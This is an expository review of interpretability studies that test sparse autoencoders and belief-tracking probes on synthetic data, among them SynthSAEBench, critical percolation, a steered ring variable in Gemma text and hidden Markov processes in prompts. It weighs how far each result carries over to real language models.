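Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that synthetic tests can be useful even when the data isn't realistic. SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. This hypothesis is true by construction in SynthSAEBench but may be only partly true in a language model. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence, since a language model may present difficulties that the benchmark lacks.

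The argument requires two conditions, one of which is that the synthetic data satisfy the method's assumptions. SynthSAEBench satisfies the linear hypothesis, but its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin later measured the effect of this limit by training a decoder of that width on the true firings, which removes all encoder errors, and got an MCC of about 0.87. The best SAE in the original benchmark reached 0.78, so more than half of its distance from a perfect score comes from the narrow dictionary and the training objective. A score below 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that the design failed.

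The other condition is that real data are at least as hard as the synthetic data in every respect that matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B. If that model has far fewer features, the benchmark is harder in this respect, and a design could fail on it but still work on the model. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, the right correlations or the right depth of hierarchy.

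We can most reliably expect a failure to carry over to language models when we know its cause and that cause is present in them too. For example, a dictionary that is too small mixes features because of its training objective, so we should expect mixing wherever features occur together and the dictionary has too few latents. An unexplained low score gives us much less reason to expect the same failure elsewhere.

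The asymmetry applies to tests of methods. For claims about networks, success on synthetic data shows what training can produce. The Mess3 experiments showed that it can produce a linear representation of beliefs, which was not obvious beforehand, but they did not show that this happens in a language model.

### Five familiar patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also make a stronger claim. They reproduced five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models, and they conclude that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to real models. The patterns are:

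- Matryoshka SAEs find good latents but reconstruct poorly.
- Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but find poor latents.
- Probes trained with labels detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
- Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

A shared pattern is evidence of resemblance only if we would not expect it in data unlike a language model's activations. Several of the shared patterns would appear in almost any data. A detector that fires more often will usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. A probe that receives the correct labels should usually beat a method that receives none. Matching pursuit can reconstruct activations well even from random directions, as the earlier calculation showed.

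The Matryoshka pattern is more informative, since it probably depends on features forming trees. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included trees because earlier work had found that SAEs struggle with hierarchical concepts, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. The pattern also didn't hold when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with different settings and a different score, and Matryoshka ranked last.

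The comparison also has a weak point on the language-model side. Much of what researchers know about SAE designs for language models comes from SAEBench, and Chanin's audit of it found a lot of noise. He ran each measure five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted latents averaged 0.094, and two single runs would need to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Probing was far steadier, and with five latents the threshold was about 0.01.

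Chanin then ranked four deliberately different SAEs by several measures, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design, the average was 0.08, so the rankings were almost independent. Researchers can therefore check whether large differences between designs carry over from synthetic data, but they can hardly check small ones.

A better test of transfer is to improve an SAE on the synthetic data and then see whether the improvement appears on a language model. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes an attempt. Chanin asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench and let it run experiments in a loop, while he occasionally made suggestions. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, which matched probes trained with labels, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change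 was to use an encoder that refines its estimate over several steps, an approach Claude adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning.

The gains have not clearly carried over to language models. The new encoder "seems to break" on them with the setting that worked on the benchmark, and with a gentler setting Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. He expects another change, which sorts latents by frequency, to help, but has not shown that it does. He suspects that Claude overfitted its changes to one synthetic model, and plans to build a set of models with different properties. A reader who had tried the same exercise reported an F1 of 0.989 with a quite different method, which was also untested on SAEBench.

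This is weak evidence against transfer, because testing one change properly on language models can cost more than $1,000 and the available measures are noisy. But the stronger claim still lacks support from the kind of test that could best provide it. An improvement from 0.88 to 0.97 is large, so if the benchmark predicted performance on language models well, some benefit should have been easy to see.

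### Growing a hierarchy from random clusters

If researchers choose a benchmark's properties by hand, a method may fail on it because of an arbitrary choice. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) instead try to derive from a simple model four properties that researchers often attribute to natural data: concepts are sparse, they form hierarchies, their frequencies follow power laws, and the data fill far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates.

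The model comes from percolation theory, the study of clusters that form at random. Each point on a grid with many dimensions has the same probability of being occupied, and neighbouring occupied points form clusters. Below a critical probability all clusters are finite, and above it an infinite one appears. At the critical probability, the number of clusters of size s falls off as s to the power −5/2, so a cluster twice as large is about 5.7 times as rare. The clusters are fractals with a dimension of 4, however many dimensions the grid has. Theory fixes both the exponent and the fractal dimension, so the experimenter doesn't need to tune them.

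The hierarchy comes from building each cluster one connection at a time, in random order. Every connection joins two smaller clusters and creates a hidden variable that all their points share. Suppose points a and b join first, creating z₁, and then c joins them, creating z₂. Each point also has a variable of its own. The network has to predict a number for each point, which is the sum of its variables divided by the square root of how many there are:

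y_a = (z₂ + z₁ + z_a)/√3 and y_c = (z₂ + z_c)/√2

Here z₂ works like a broad category, z₁ like a subcategory, and z_a like a detail of one example. Simulating the grid directly would be impractical, but Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson found an algorithm that samples a cluster and its hierarchy in time almost proportional to the cluster's size.

One network was trained on a single cluster of 200,000 points and another on a mixture of clusters. Linear probes recovered the hidden variables more accurately from the networks' activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for broad categories, perhaps because a point's position already reveals them. The layers showed no clear progression from broad to fine categories.

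One weakness of the task as a test of whether networks learn hierarchies is that simply copying the value of the nearest data point works about as well as the network. On the single cluster, both had an R² of 0.94. On the mixture, the network had 0.88 and copying had 0.86. A network might therefore do well by storing examples, without computing anything that corresponds to the tree. The probes cannot exclude this, and Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson did not run any interventions.

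Critical percolation removes some arbitrary choices, but the claim that natural data resemble it is an assumption. The model has categories and subcategories but no parts that combine into wholes, as words combine into phrases. It also produces vectors, each with a number attached, instead of sequences of tokens, so it can't yet stand in for text. No one knows whether it would be easier or harder for SAEs than SynthSAEBench. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest checking whether SAEs trained on it show known problems such as absorption. Because the model specifies only the data and the network learns its own activations, this test would be more demanding than one where the experimenter also designs the activations.

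### A ring hidden in ordinary text

Jerpelea instead kept real text and added one variable he controlled, the hidden chain that moves around a ring of eight states. The text came from Gemma-2-2B. From a sparse autoencoder for that model, he chose eight directions that were nearly perpendicular, did not fire together on ordinary text, and affected the model's output. At every token he added one of them to the activations in layers 12 to 23. Adding the direction at a single layer had not been enough, because later layers undid the change.

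The chain selected the direction. At each token it stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one, so it remained in a state for 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens in this way and trained a 110-million-parameter transformer, the *student*, on the text alone. The text looks ordinary only at a glance. In one excerpt, for example, a game "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim".

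The ideal belief can be computed even though the text is complex, because Jerpelea made sure that past steering affected the next token only through the words already written. An observer who has the writing model can run it once for each steering direction and compute the probability of the token that actually came next under each. These probabilities replace the emission probabilities in the usual belief update.

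A typical token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. Over an average stay of 20 tokens, that adds up to 1 to 2 nats, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 3 to 7. Even the ideal observer therefore identifies the correct state only 76.2% of the time.

The linear probe reached an R² of 0.49 on the student and 0.41 on the control without the ring. It also predicted the state correctly 57.7% of the time on the student and 52% on the control, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On a third student, trained on text without any steering, the probe had a low R² but still predicted the state correctly more often than chance, because the eight directions correspond to features of ordinary language.

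So a transformer trained on text tracks a planted variable, though far less precisely than the small networks tracked their beliefs on Mess3. It falls short partly because it is compared with an ideal observer that has the writing model itself, which is more than 20 times the student's size. The student has to infer from text alone how each direction changes the wording.

Jerpelea also asked whether the states themselves lie on a ring in the student's activations. The initial evidence for this was that the distances between the states' average activations had a correlation of 0.45 with their distances around the ring, compared with 0.11 in the student trained on unsteered text. But the carry-over from the previous state, described earlier, can produce such a correlation by itself. The unsteered student was a poor control for this artefact because it hardly tracked the states and so had little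 to carry over.

In the stricter test, on text before the first switch, the true order ranked first of 2,520 and explained 38% of the variance. A random order explains 2/7 on average, or 29%, because the eight averages vary in seven dimensions once their overall mean is removed, and a circle accounts for two of those. The ring is therefore a modest part of the geometry. The ranking is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the true order would come first by luck once in 2,520 times, or at most about 0.5% of the time if Jerpelea picked the most favourable of the student's 12 layers.

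The study used one ring, one set of directions and one writing model. It included no interventions, so it doesn't establish that the student uses the ring to predict text. Jerpelea also points out that planting a variable, even in a better experiment, shows that transformers learn such a structure when it is present, but natural text may not contain variables that behave this way. He proposes using a model's training text to estimate how a natural variable changes over time, then using the estimate to predict the geometry in that model.

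### A known process inside a prompt

Researchers can also test an existing language model on data from a known process. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) put long sequences from hidden Markov models into the prompts of 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used 75 versions of a four-state process, which differed in how quickly the influence of past states fades, how noisy the symbols are and how many there are. Without further training, the models' predictions approached the ideal ones as the sequence grew, with some exceptions.

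Unlike in the earlier tasks, the language model must estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence in its prompt as well as update its belief. A network trained on Mess3 can store those probabilities in its weights, so it only has to update its belief.

Dai and colleagues searched for the ideal belief in the 28-layer Qwen-3-1.7B. They reduced the activations to their leading principal components so that a probe could not rely on directions that hardly vary. For a three-state process, nine components were enough for a high R² in some early and late layers. With 243 components, the belief was almost perfectly decodable from layer 1 onwards, and the plotted beliefs resembled a noisier version of the fractal from the Mess3 experiment.

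When a belief appears after so little computation, the probe may be succeeding because the activations retain recent symbols, as they did in the untrained networks that scored well. Interventions give better evidence. Dai and colleagues replaced the activation at the latest symbol with one from another sequence, and in later layers the prediction changed accordingly. When the chain forgot slowly and the symbols were noisy, however, replacement failed in layers 0 to 2, even though the probe worked there and they had replaced the whole activation. This is probably because they changed only one position, so later layers could still read the original history from earlier positions. If so, the model must do much of the relevant computation after layer 2.

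Dai and colleagues also asked which prediction method the model uses. A *bigram* predictor looks only at the latest symbol. Its output was easy to decode whether the symbols were noisy or clear, but editing that output affected the model's predictions only when the symbols were clear. Among the approximate methods they tested, a predictor that weights the last four symbols had the strongest effects. They conclude that language models use such finite-window approximations instead of exact belief updates.

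That conclusion goes further than the evidence. For this candidate, they edited its predicted scores for the next symbol and counted an edit as successful if the model's output then matched the candidate's own prediction. A candidate whose predictions are close to the model's will do well on this test, whatever the model computes internally. When the chain forgot slowly, the model's predictions were closest to those of the finite-window predictor.

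They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process and found that its output weights closely matched those of a linear predictor on the last eight symbols. This fits Piotrowski and colleagues' finding that one attention layer can only add up separate shifts from past symbols, with older symbols counting for less. The result therefore applies to one-layer networks, and a model with 28 layers could make its predictions differently.

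Results also varied between language models. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe again recovered the ideal belief with a high R², but no intervention worked, not even replacing the whole activation. This model predicted the sequences poorly. At the last layer, replacing the whole activation gives the prediction the model would have made for the other sequence, so the failure there means that the model's ordinary predictions do not follow the belief, even though a probe can recover it.

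### Thirteen candidates in Gemma

Dai and colleagues knew the process because they wrote it into the prompt. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs about ordinary text, where nobody knows the process. If a model tracks three hidden states, its beliefs should fill a triangle, and four states should give a tetrahedron. The search has three stages:

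1. Sort the directions of a sparse autoencoder into clusters that span similar subspaces.
2. For each cluster, fit a small network that describes every activation as a mixture of a few extreme points, the corners.
3. Keep the clusters that three or more corners describe well.

Levinson first checked the method on a transformer trained on a known process with the same kinds of components as the factored experiment. The method found a separate cluster for each component, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89 and an average of 0.61. These figures come from the best of many combinations of settings. A researcher can use the true beliefs to pick that combination when the process is known, but has no known true beliefs to use for a language model.

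In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the search returned 13 candidate clusters. When Levinson grouped the same autoencoder directions at random, only three groups passed the same geometric screening. This is some evidence that the candidate clusters have structure that random groups lack.

A shape with corners need not represent a belief, because several latents can cover neighbouring parts of a space without the model tracking any mixture of them. Levinson therefore tested whether the mixture proportions predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster. Five of the 13 clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random groups did. (A table caption says that one random group passed, but the listed figures show none.)

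This contrast is weaker than it looks. If random groups passed as often as the real clusters, all three random groups would fail 23% of the time, since (8/13)³ is 0.23. The p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ mean only that the mixture did better for all 50 tokens tested. They also treat those tokens as independent, although their probabilities come from the same samples. The mixture uses every latent in the cluster, so it could beat a single latent by combining information, and the best pair of latents would be a fairer comparison.

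Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards each corner and had a second language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The eight clusters with descriptions clear enough for this test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, so the test hardly distinguishes the two.

The highest score, 0.419, belongs to a cluster that seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. It is also the only one of the eight to pass the prediction test, and Levinson considers it the strongest case. However, its mixture helped only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief divided between states should matter most, the mixture had an R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best single latent. The second-person corner is also doubtful, because the judge recognised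 its text only 7% of the time. Without it, the cluster only contrasts third-person with first-person text, and Levinson had excluded shapes with two corners from the search because they are indistinguishable from an ordinary linear feature.

Levinson presents the results as preliminary and says confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden states. Abdullah X sets similar conditions for extending his own tests to natural language. The candidate variable must be specified independently of the method, the final examples must not be used to fit it, and controls must check whether the visible context already explains the result. Jerpelea's student model could meet most of these conditions now. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on it and run Levinson's search using text that looks roughly natural and has a known belief for every token.
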